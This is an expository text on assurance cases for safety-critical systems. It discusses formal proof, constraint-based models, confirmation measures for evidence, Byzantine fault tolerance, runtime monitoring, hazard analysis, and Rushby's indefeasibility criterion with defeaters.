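Checking an assurance argument already took negligible computing time in 2010. The effort goes into formalising the argument and into the much harder proofs about programs that a case uses as evidence. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel that is the standard example of a large verified program, took 20 person-years of expert work. Rushby nevertheless considered the formal verification of software "increasingly practical and cost-effective" in 2013.

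Developers who cannot pay for years of expert work can aim for a narrower proof. For example, they might prove that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They can use this result as evidence in an assurance case, but the case must also state the proof's conditions. If a product runs the library in several threads, or feeds it larger inputs, the proof is still correct but does not cover that product.

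## Epistemic doubt: whether the premises are true

A proof's conditions are premises, and somebody has to find out whether they hold for the real product. A machine can confirm that a car stops within 46 metres if its brakes slow it by 9 metres per second every second, but not that the real brakes achieve that rate. How hard the rate is to confirm depends partly on how the engineers record what they know.

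### Constraints instead of simulations

Developers often record what they know about the physical world in a simulation model, a program that computes how a car or an aircraft behaves from one moment to the next. They run it, compare the results with experience, and correct it. Rushby objected in 2013 that such models contain both too much and too little for an assurance case. In his example, the simulation of a car's braking system has equations for the exact deceleration in given circumstances, which is more than the case needs. It gives the maximum stopping distance, which the case may well need, only indirectly.

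Rushby proposed recording the knowledge as constraints, and wrote in his slides, "Our task is to describe the world, not to implement it". A constraint limits what can happen without specifying exactly what will happen, as in "from 100 km/h on a dry, level road, the car stops within 46 metres". To make a simulation run, its author has to supply details such as tyre grip and brake temperature, and a reader can doubt every one of them, whereas the constraint gives the reader a single statement to check.

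One logical reason to prefer the constraint is that it is at least as probable as the equations. If the equations imply that the car stops within 46 metres, a longer stop would refute both the equations and the constraint, but the equations can also be wrong in many ways that leave the constraint true. The constraint supports fewer conclusions, though. One that allows 60 metres is easier to believe, but it doesn't prove that the car stops within 46. A hundred successful test runs also don't establish a maximum, because a maximum is a claim about every stop the car will ever make.

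Engineers can run a simulation and see whether its behaviour looks right. They cannot run a set of constraints in the same way, because many different futures satisfy it. Rushby thought that solvers had removed this obstacle. In a method called bounded model checking, engineers describe the system by its state at successive steps, s₀, s₁, ..., sₖ. They write a formula I for the permitted starting states, a formula T for the permitted changes from one state to the next, and a property P that should always hold. The solver then looks for values that satisfy

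I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬(P(s₀) ∧ ... ∧ P(sₖ)).

Any values the solver finds describe a sequence of events that obeys all the constraints but violates the property. If none exist, the property holds for at least k steps, and engineers can sometimes extend the result to runs of any length by induction. The solver covers every run that the constraints permit, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time.

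### An Airbus that climbs when its pilots expect to descend

Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, tried this on a known problem with older Airbus autopilots. When the aircraft flew too fast during a descent, a protection system changed the autopilot's mode. If the target altitude was above the aircraft, the new mode made it climb. Crews on approach normally set the target to the altitude they would need if they had to abandon the landing, so a descending aircraft could suddenly climb hard when its pilots did not expect it.

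An accurate model of the flight would need differential equations. Bass and colleagues replaced them with a few constraints: the aircraft does not lose height with its nose up, does not gain height with its nose down, and stays at the same altitude with its nose level. They modeled the pilots as having only an expectation (climb, descend or fly level) and a few actions, such as extending the flaps. They then checked whether the aircraft could ever climb strongly while the pilots expected to descend.

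The solver found a five-step violation in a fraction of a second, but it was absurd because the airspeed jumped from 200 to 401, just above the limit of 400, in a single step. No constraint prevented this, so the team limited airspeed changes to 10 per step, tied altitude more closely to the angle of the nose, and ran the search again. In the next violation, the aircraft is at an altitude of 3,000 with a target of 3,291. The pilots begin a descent and extend the flaps, which lowers the maximum speed from 400 to 180. Its airspeed is about 200, so the protection system intervenes and the aircraft climbs.

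Something very similar happened on 24 September 1994, when a Tarom Airbus A310 approaching Paris pitched up violently and stalled. Rushby (2016) reports in lecture slides on the same example, *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, that he and colleagues at Georgia Tech also reproduced the solver's scenario in a simulator. The example shows that crude constraints can expose a real problem. But the team knew what it was looking for, and Airbus had already changed the protection system, so we can't tell from this example how often engineers would find an unknown problem this way.

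A constraint that is too loose produces false alarms, such as the leap in airspeed, but engineers can inspect these and tighten the model. A false constraint is more serious because the solver never considers the behaviour it excludes, which may hide a real danger. For example, the rule that an aircraft with its nose up does not lose height is false in a stall. This does little harm in a search for unexpected climbs, but it would be dangerous in a search for unexpected losses of height.

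### Premises that the designer had not stated

A solver can also show that an argument needs a premise nobody has written down. Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* works through the example of a self-checking pair, a common arrangement in aircraft. Two identical controllers receive the same sensor data and calculate the same commands. A checker passes on one controller's commands and raises a fault flag if the two disagree. The designers want to claim that unless the flag is up, the commands are those a fault-free controller would have sent.

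The informal argument is that the two controllers fail independently, so a comparison will expose a fault in either. The solver found a case in which both controllers were faulty and produced the same wrong command. Rushby excluded this case with an explicit assumption. He then added the device that distributes the sensor data, since real hardware can deliver different values to the two controllers, and the solver found two more ways for the pair to fail. The proof eventually succeeded with three assumptions, and dropping any one of them makes it fail:

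- If both controllers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the controllers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If the controllers receive the same input, it is the correct one.

This is more useful than the single word "independent" because engineers can act on each assumption. They can look for causes that might affect both controllers, such as a shared power supply, and estimate how often two faulty controllers would happen to agree. They can have the checker compare inputs as well as outputs to address the assumption about different inputs. They also have to examine the device that distributes the data.

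The solver could find the two assumptions about inputs only because Rushby had thought to model that device. The model still has no power supplies, so searching it cannot reveal that the controllers share one. It is harder to tell whether a model or a list of hazards has left something out than whether a stated premise is true, but the stated premises need evidence too.

### What evidence measures and what it means

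If engineers make forty test stops and the longest is 44 metres, the tests directly establish only what happened in those forty stops. Using them as evidence that the car always stops within 46 metres requires a further inference. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for two claims in Assurance 2.0. A claim about "something measured" states what the evidence is, and a claim about "something useful" states what it means for the system. In their software example, the measured claim is that the developers ran requirements-based tests and achieved a certain code coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The case must justify the step from the first claim to the second by citing a theory of testing, which may need its own assurance case.

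The measured claim can be false as well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want the case to establish that the team tested the real product, that the measuring equipment was trustworthy, and that the team followed a sound test procedure. For the car, an engineer might find that the speedometer read high, so the forty stops began at 95 km/h, an error that better statistics on the forty distances would not correct.

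More often the trouble lies between the two claims. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a famous story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would best improve the survival of its aircraft, and it asked the Statistical Research Group in New York, where Abraham Wald worked. Its own examination of damaged aircraft returning from combat had produced these figures:

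| Part of the aircraft | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the aircraft | 1.80 |

The measured claim is that the fuselage has the heaviest damage of the three named parts. This seems to support the useful claim that the fuselage needs armour most, but that claim is about survival. A reader who compares the two claims can see that something must connect damage to survival, and may then notice that every aircraft in the sample had survived. The data show that an aircraft can come home with many holes in its fuselage. Wald concluded that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come home, and advised putting the armour where the bullet holes were not.

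Wald's conclusion depends on the premise that enemy fire hits all parts of an aircraft about equally per square foot. If so, the engines of the whole fleet took roughly as many hits per square foot as the rest, and the gap between 1.11 and 1.80 reflects aircraft that never returned. If gunners had tended to miss the engines, the same table would be little help in deciding where to put armour. Distinguishing measured claims from useful ones shows the author where such a premise is needed, but does not supply it.

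### How much the evidence contributed

Once the claims are clear, someone has to judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful one. One measure is the posterior probability P(C | E), which is an expert's subjective probability, or degree of belief, that claim C is true after seeing evidence E. This can be high even if the evidence barely changed the expert's belief. For example, an expert who was 89 per cent sure of the brakes before the tests and 90 per cent sure afterwards has learned almost nothing from them. If the assurance case presents the tests as the reason for believing the claim, it is misleading, because nearly all the belief came from somewhere else and may never have been examined.

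Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which compare belief before and after the evidence. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

P(C) is the prior probability, the expert's belief before seeing the evidence. The measure is positive if the evidence raises the probability of the claim, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it lowers it. Another comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing during their wartime work on codes:

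Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

This measure compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, it is also the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's odds after the evidence to its odds before, where a claim with probability p has odds p/(1 − p).

Suppose an expert's probability for a claim rises from a neutral 0.5 to 0.9. Using base-10 logarithms, Keynes' measure is log(0.9/0.5) = log 1.8, or about 0.26. The odds rise from 1 to 9, so Good's measure is log 9, or about 0.95. The table compares this case with some others.

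| Case | Before | After | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then confident | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Neutral, then very confident | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Almost confident, then confident | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Positive test for a rare disease | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and suggest also asking the expert for the judgements behind Good's measure. The score is low as much because of the measure as because of the evidence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an expert who starts at 0.5 can never score more than log 2, or 0.30, on Keynes' measure. Keynes' measure therefore barely separates a confident expert from a very confident one, even when the second thinks the claim is only a tenth as likely to be false. Good's measure separates them clearly. If evidence had to score at least 0.4 on Keynes' measure,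 even a conclusive proof of a claim that started at 0.5 would be rejected.

The disease case, adapted from Bloomfield and Rushby, shows why a high confirmation score is not enough either. One person in a hundred has the disease. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Among a hundred people there will be about one true positive and ten false ones, so a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1 per cent to only 9 per cent, and the claim that the person is ill is still probably false. An assurance case needs evidence that both raises confidence in a claim substantially and leaves it high.

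Good's formula is useful in practice because it forces people to consider how the evidence might have arisen if the claim were false. Good published an example in which a black raven is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first also has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This was about ten times as likely in the second world, so Good's measure is about −1. An engineer can meet the same problem with a long list of repaired faults, which might come from a thorough search of a good program or an ordinary search of a bad one.

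The measures can also help catch careless judgements. Bayes' rule makes Keynes' measure equal to log [P(E | C) / P(E)], so an expert can estimate it in two ways. Suppose the expert who moved from 0.5 to 0.9 also thinks that a sound system would pass the tests with probability 0.9, and that the overall chance of a pass was 0.8. The first two numbers give a ratio of 1.8 and the last two give 1.125, so at least one of the four is wrong.

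Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence for a claim with several parts must support every part. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, which is strong confirmation on either measure. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still one half. Similarly, tests of braking on dry roads raise the probability that a car brakes well on both dry and wet roads, but they may provide little evidence about braking on wet ones.

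It is unclear how well engineers can estimate such probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people are naturally good at weighing evidence, even when psychologists find them poor at probability. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby think people were instead judging which description the evidence supports better. That may be so, but being able to rank two descriptions of Linda does not show that people can put numbers on software tests. Bloomfield and Rushby do not strictly require a numerical score for accepting evidence, and would accept an informal judgement that uses the same ideas.

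### Why different kinds of evidence add more

Developers who want more support for a claim can repeat the tests they already have or look for evidence of another kind. Suppose they have evidence E₁ and are considering E₂. Bloomfield and Rushby derive from the rules of probability that

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim. It is large if E₂ is expected when the claim is true but would otherwise surprise even someone who already knows E₁.

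Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. After a first round of tests, an engineer gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a program can never crash by dividing by zero. A program without this fault would certainly pass a second round of similar tests, but one with the fault has already passed one round, so it would probably pass another, say with probability 0.95. The overall probability of a pass is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and a pass raises the engineer's belief only from 0.8 to 0.81. Suppose the engineer instead uses static analysis, which examines the code without running it and would miss the fault only 30 per cent of the time. The probability of a clean result is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and a clean result raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.93.

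A second kind of evidence is most useful when it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. If a test team and a static analysis tool both check a program against the same mistaken requirement, both may find it correct even though it does the wrong thing. Using both methods is hardly better for catching an error in the requirement than using one of them twice.

### Exchanging one doubt for the other

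Better evidence makes a premise more credible. Designers can also drop the premise and use a more complex mechanism that works without it, which exchanges epistemic doubt for logic doubt. Rushby illustrated this exchange with Byzantine faults, and his example shows how much complexity the weaker assumption adds.

According to Rushby, many fault-tolerant systems fail because their components fail in ways the designers did not assume. For example, a broken unit may send a weak electrical signal whose voltage lies between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads a 0 and another a 1. This violates the natural assumption that a broken unit sends the same message to every receiver. Rushby notes that such faults are more common than people generally realise and that few aircraft systems can tolerate them.

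Suppose unit A reads a speed sensor and sends the reading to units B and C. The working units must all use the same value, and if A is working, it must be the value A sent. B receives 100 from A, but C reports to B that it received 120. B can determine that A or C is faulty, but not which. B must use 100 in case C is faulty, because a working A would have sent that value. But if A is faulty, C is in the same position as B. It has received 120 from A and a report of 100 from B, so it must use 120 in case B is faulty. B and C then use different values even though both are working.

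More rounds of questions do not help. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that three units cannot solve this problem if one may behave arbitrarily and the messages carry no unforgeable signatures, but four can. A sends its reading to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values, or an agreed default if there is none. If A is faulty and sends 100, 120 and 140, the other three all have the same three values and make the same choice. If C is faulty and A is working and sends 100, B has 100 from A, 100 through D and an unknown value from C, so it chooses 100, and so does D.

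The number of units needed to tolerate one faulty unit therefore depends on what the designers assume about it:

| Assumption about the faulty unit | Units needed | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| It falls silent | 2 | Use the unit that still responds |
| It may send a wrong value, but the same one to everybody | 3 | Take a majority vote |
| It may send different values, but cannot forge another unit's signature | 3 | Exchange signed messages |
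| It may do anything | 4 | Exchange messages in two rounds, then vote |

The four-unit design's most important remaining assumption is that no more than one unit is faulty, which becomes less likely as units are added. Suppose each unit fails with probability 0.001 during a flight, independently of the others. The probability of two or more failures is about 3 in a million with three units and 6 in a million with four. However, the three-unit design with simple voting may also be defeated by a single faulty unit that sends different values. A single failure occurs in about 3 flights per thousand. If one in a thousand of these failures takes this form, the three-unit design's risk rises by 3 in a million and the two designs are equally safe. If the proportion is higher, the four-unit design is safer. Few engineers could show that the proportion is below one in a thousand, so there is a good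 case for the four-unit design's weaker assumption about how units fail.

That calculation assumes that the mechanism works. A simple broadcast to three units takes three messages, while the four-unit exchange takes nine, plus a default value and rules for late or missing messages. Rushby warns that mechanisms meant to prevent failure can become the main source of it. He proposes proving the mechanism correct for a stated number and kind of faults, and separately estimating how likely the real faults are to stay within those limits. The proof addresses the logic doubt, and the estimate shows how much epistemic doubt remains.

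Signatures involve the same trade-off. They let a design tolerate more faults with a given number of units, but they add the assumption that a faulty unit cannot forge another unit's signature. If the signature scheme has a flaw, the algorithm can fail. Security engineers have a further reason to prefer weak assumptions, because an attacker, unlike a random fault, will look for the assumption that is easiest to break.

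### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions are impossible to verify in advance but easy to check later. No test before a car goes on sale can show that its owner will replace worn tyres, but a sensor might detect the wear. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) suggested taking the assumptions to monitor from the assurance case. If an argument has the form "given assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design satisfies the requirement", then A₁ to Aₙ are also the things to watch in operation. If the engineers have written the assumptions formally, software can generate some of the monitors.

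A violated assumption does not always mean that an accident is near, because the system may not need that assumption at the time. The response can range from logging the violation to attempting recovery. A monitor also needs something definite to detect. If the assumption is only that an event will eventually happen, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the event may still come. Adding a deadline solves this, as in "The fuel pumps activate at least once per hour."

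Other assumptions are hard to check even during operation. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was receiving essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart algorithm was designed on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Rushby thinks a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because a system often cannot identify its faulty components, which is what makes fault tolerance difficult.

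Rushby suggests looking for unusual behaviour instead. During thorough testing, engineers can record which paths a program follows and which relations between its variables always hold. They can then set an alarm to go off if the program departs from that pattern in service. The alarm may mean that an assumption has failed, or only that the tests never covered a harmless situation. If the second is more likely, he would record the event and not intervene.

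Monitoring could also make it easier to accept mechanisms that are hard to analyse. An adaptive flight controller changes its own behaviour in flight, for example to keep a damaged aircraft under control. A conventional controller relies on the assumption that the aircraft still responds much as it did when the controller was designed. An adaptive controller relies less on that assumption, but it is harder to show that it will always behave safely. In his 2013 slides, Rushby cited adaptive control as a case where this exchange had failed to win acceptance, writing that the US Federal Aviation Administration "disallows adaptive control due to logic doubt".

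That label seems only partly right. Whether a learning rule keeps an aircraft stable under stated conditions is a question of logic, but predicting what conditions a damaged wing will create takes knowledge of the world. Rushby's own earlier account of the difficulty involves both. Under DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software at the time, developers were expected to specify and verify all of a program's behaviour before certification, but an adaptive controller learns some of its behaviour in flight.

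He proposed flying with conventional controls and switching to the adaptive controller only when a monitor finds that the assumptions behind the conventional controls have failed. By then the aircraft may be doomed anyway, so a regulator might accept more doubt about the adaptive controller. However, the regulator would have to be extremely confident in the switch, because a false alarm would put a healthy aircraft under the less trusted controller.

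An incident in 1997 shows how a false alarm can do harm. The pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset when their display system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. The reading was correct, but the system's designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the system treated it as an error and reset itself, and the pilots' displays went blank.

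## Epistemic doubt: whether anything has been left out

The designers of those displays had thought of a fast roll before they dismissed it, but nobody can test or monitor an assumption about a danger that nobody has thought of. In 2013 Rushby suspected that showing that engineers' knowledge is complete, for example that they have identified every hazard, would be much harder than showing that it is accurate.

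### Why nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete

Engineers can prove that some lists are complete. A car has a definite set of parts, so a computer can confirm that an argument covers every one. Hazards have no such master list. A team could define the possible hazards as the bad states of a formal model and have a solver search them all, but the search would cover only the hazards that the model can represent. Adding the missing power supplies to the model of the self-checking pair, for instance, would not show that nothing else is missing.

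Engineers therefore use systematic methods to prompt their imagination. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take the components one at a time, list the ways each could fail, and trace the effects on the system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team takes each intended flow or action and applies a fixed set of guidewords to it. For the intention "the car brakes when the driver presses the pedal", the guidewords might suggest these deviations:

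| Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake |
| More | The car brakes harder than the driver intended |
| Late | Braking begins after a delay |
| Part of | Only the left wheels brake |
| As well as | The car brakes and the steering locks |

The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what harm could follow. FMEA starts from failures, so it can miss an accident in which every component works as designed. HAZOP can catch such an accident, but only if it involves a flow or action in the description the team started from. Rushby regards FMEA and fault tree analysis as incomplete manual searches of a system's possible states, directed towards the paths most likely to be informative. He would also like solvers to search abstract models of the system.

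Neither method proves that the list is complete, so the team has to appeal to the method's record. Rushby compares this to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that knowledge is belief obtained by a generally reliable method. A team may believe its list is complete because it followed a method that has usually found the hazards of similar systems.

How much weight a method's track record deserves depends on how similar the new system is to those the method has been used on. Decades of use on chemical plants may be weak evidence that it will find the hazards of a new kind of medical device. The record is also likely to make the method look better than it is, because a missed hazard is recorded only when someone discovers it, often through an accident.

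### How an argument carries this doubt

When an argument divides a claim over hazards, as Holloway's does, doubt about completeness is doubt about the side-claim that the hazards listed are all the hazards, alone and in combination.

For some steps, arithmetic or logic settles the side-claim. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds. If its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the side-claim is that passing work between them takes no more than the remaining millisecond. Other divisions need more care. For example, an aircraft can be unsafe even when its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. When the division is over hazards, support for the side-claim has to come from evidence about which hazard analysis method the team used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked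 before.

The words "in combination" greatly increase the number of cases to consider. Twenty hazards form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Nobody will examine them all individually, so the evidence for the side-claim must also include reasons for dismissing most of them in groups, such as the fact that two hazards arise in different phases of a journey.

Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty the problem of provisos. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if it is encased in something rigid or if somebody is hammering one end flat. The list of exceptions has no obvious end. Carl Hempel thought this raised a serious question about how scientific theories work, but other philosophers rejected his conclusion. An assurance case raises the question of how the developers know they have not overlooked a necessary assumption.

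As with hazards, Rushby argues that developers should explicitly claim that their assumptions are sufficient and support this claim with evidence. He concedes that they can never be certain, but he prefers a case in which they declare "this is where we make our stand" to one in which they only admit that there may be further exceptions.

Graydon correctly objects that this only moves the inductive step and leaves the doubt just as large. But a reviewer now knows where the doubt is, and can ask who took part in the HAZOP and what information they had.

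### The stopped clock and Tom Grabit

Rushby turned to epistemology to decide how good a justification must be. Philosophers since Plato have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, Alice knows that it is two o'clock if she believes it, has a good reason to believe it, and is right.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and few philosophers now accept that analysis in its basic form. Bertrand Russell had already described a case with the same pattern. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. She is right only because she happened to look at the broken clock at the right moment.

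An engineer would probably blame Alice's justification, since she never considered that the clock might be faulty. Many philosophers agree, and have tried to save the analysis by requiring a better justification. Ramsey's requirement of a reliable process is one such attempt, but it does not specify what makes a process reliable. A more widely accepted proposal is that the justification must be indefeasible, meaning that it has no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, because if Alice came to believe it, her original belief would no longer be justified.

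Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson showed in 1969 that this is still too simple. We see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book and conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to us, Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement is a defeater. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Her dementia defeats the defeater, so it seems that we knew all along. Knowledge must then require that every defeater is itself defeated. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because something might also defeat the evidence of her dementia.

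Rushby departs from the philosophers by dropping the requirement of truth, because only an omniscient being could check it. He also rejects beliefs that happen to be true but are badly justified. If engineers measure a car's stopping distance with a faulty speedometer, their case for its safety is poor even if the car is safe. He keeps indefeasibility as the standard for justification. A case meets it when no new information would make us retract our belief in the case or, "more realistically", when we cannot imagine any that would. A sound case also needs a valid argument and strong enough evidence.

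He notes that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had defined truth in a similar way, as what endless investigation would tend to make people believe. Russell complained that this confused truth with what people can find out. Rushby likes the definition for that very reason, because engineers have only the results of their investigations to rely on.

No set of tests covers everything, so no system could meet the standard if every gap in the evidence counted against it. Rushby therefore distinguishes "graduated" from "noetic" defeat. Evidence is open to graduated defeat when it is partial, as forty test stops are, and developers manage this by doing more tests or adding another kind of evidence. A noetic defeater, such as having tested a different car from the one on sale, removes the basis of the evidence altogether, and developers must eliminate every defeater of this kind.

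Bloomfield and Rushby likewise allow some doubts to remain, as long as the developers have identified them and are confident that these doubts would not change the decision. They use indefeasibility as a stopping rule for judging when developers and assessors have done enough.

### Can anyone test for indefeasibility?

One objection is that the search for defeaters could go on forever and waste effort on ones that turn out to be harmless. Rushby replies that if a case is indefeasible, its authors can quickly dismiss a new objection for reasons they have already recorded. This reassures a reviewer of a finished case, but it is less help to developers halfway through. They do not know whether their case is indefeasible, and they still have to do the work that will later make objections easy to answer.

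Rushby has a better answer to the worry that reviewers will raise frivolous objections, which is to record each objection with its reply so that nobody needs to raise it again. In his example, an argument relies on the premise that all men are mortal, and a reviewer objects that he owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown". The authors reply that James Brown is dead. Authors might pad a case with replies to implausible objections, but Rushby expects engineering managers to prevent this by screening proposed defeaters for relevance.

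The hardest objection concerns unknown unknowns, since nobody can know that they have thought of everything. Rushby replies by turning the doubt into a question about evidence, as with the side-claim about hazards. He also sees the standard's strictness as its main benefit, because it requires developers to argue that they have thought of everything.

Probably no one can test the statement "we cannot imagine any new information that would change our decision". Taken literally, it is false for every case, because anyone can imagine a report that would change the decision, such as one that the brakes failed on ten cars last week. The standard must therefore concern credible information, and Bloomfield and Rushby do restrict it to "credible doubts and objections". But people disagree about what is credible. The designers of the displays on Flight 903 would have judged that they met this standard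 for roll rates above 40 degrees per second.

A new defeater can prove that a team was wrong to consider its case indefeasible, but failing to find one proves little, because a tired or inexperienced team will also fail. An organisation can, however, test the search. It can give the case to reviewers with a different background and see how many serious defeaters they add, or plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers catch. The results would be the same kind of evidence as HAZOP's track record. Indefeasibility is therefore more useful as a requirement for how people search than as a property anyone can observe in the finished case.

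### From a vague doubt to a decision

In Assurance 2.0, someone who is uneasy about part of a case attaches a doubt to that part of the diagram. As soon as they do, the software stops treating the argument as valid, even if the doubt is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Developers are supposed to raise doubts about their own work, and some teams organise the search for them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 report from a project that Bloomfield led, describes a series of workshops for identifying defeaters.

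Somebody then has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a defeater with a specific claim, such as "on worn tyres the car needs more than 46 metres to stop". The defeater gets its own small assurance case, with evidence for or against it. There are three possible outcomes.

- The investigators sustain the defeater. Tests on worn tyres show a stopping distance of 58 metres, so the developers must change the argument or the car. They might restrict the claim to tyres with enough tread and add a sensor that detects wear. They then mark the defeater as addressed, and the software treats it as a comment.
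- The investigators refute the defeater, using counter-evidence or a further defeater aimed at the first. The original argument stands, and the record remains for later reviewers who have the same worry.
- The developers accept the defeater as a residual doubt. They must show that the risk is below a threshold of concern, considering both the chance that they have misjudged the doubt and the worst that could happen if they have.

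Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks from residual doubts into four levels, because many small doubts can add up.

| Level | Meaning | What the developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep count of them |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts that stays below the threshold | Accept the group |
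| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Accept them |

Programming style warnings from a static analysis tool might be negligible. Warnings that the tool cannot resolve and people must judge by hand are minor. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that ten of these minor warnings might be acceptable but not a hundred.

A case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways, so the order of work matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a systematic way to prioritize defeaters, including those found after the system enters service, so that the team deals with the most significant first.

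How well a team records its defeaters also matters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and found that engineers still document defeaters in an ad hoc way. They derived 16 criteria for a good record and designed a standard card that covers who raised a defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team responded. One criterion is that the card should give a reason for dismissing a defeater as well as for raising one. Suppose a team dismisses a worry about a drone in high winds because the drone will fly only below 50 metres. If the operator later raises the limit, the worry returns, but readers will notice only if the card gives the reason it was dismissed. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how practitioners use them.

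### How a doubt travels up the argument

While defeaters are under investigation, readers need to know which parts of the case they can still rely on. The software marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby use different rules for exploratory defeaters, which only call a claim into question, and exact defeaters, which are the precise negation of the claim they point to.

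| Value of the defeater | Claim under an exploratory defeater | Claim under an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| False | As if the defeater were absent | True |

An exploratory defeater that is true or unsupported overrides any support the claim has from elsewhere. If the defeater is unsupported, someone has to finish investigating it, and if it is true, the developers have to repair the main argument or the system.

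The distinction between exploratory and exact defeaters matters most when one defeater challenges another. Suppose the claim is that the car stops within 46 metres, and a defeater asserts that on worn tyres it does not. An engineer replies that the test on worn tyres took place on a damp road. This reply is an exploratory defeater. Even if true, it only discredits the test, so the assertion about worn tyres becomes unsupported and the claim about the car stays unsupported. To restore the claim, the engineer needs an exact defeater, "on worn tyres the car does stop within 46 metres", supported by new tests on a dry road. Bloomfield and Rushby write more loosely that a sustained second defeater refutes the first, but under their detailed rules this holds only if the second is exact.

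Values then pass up through the reasoning steps. A parent claim is true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, even if a subclaim is false.

As in Holloway's case, a parent claim can be true even when its subclaim is false. Suppose the subclaim is that the car slows by at least 9 metres per second every second, and careful tests give 8.95. The subclaim is false, but the car still stops in 45.9 metres, so the parent claim that it stops within 46 metres is true. Inferring that a parent is false because its subclaim is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Only an exact defeater can make an ordinary claim false. The software cannot infer that the parent is true either, because in classical logic "if A then B" holds whenever A is false, whether B is true or false.

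### Counting the doubts that a team has removed

In 2013 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed building the whole case out of doubts. Their method, eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Whoever writes the case lists the reasons to doubt each claim, each item of evidence and each rule of inference, and then tries to eliminate them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* describes the markers that end a branch. For example, the writer marks an inference rule "Is OK" if it is a tautology, since nothing could undercut it.

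In Assurance 2.0, the same idea can be expressed by attaching the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and trying to refute it. In classical logic, refuting the defeater establishes the claim. But refuting it means ruling out every way the system could be unsafe, which still requires a complete list of those ways.

Eliminative argumentation comes with a measure of progress that its users call Baconian probability. Rushby gives it as

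number of doubts eliminated ÷ number of doubts considered.

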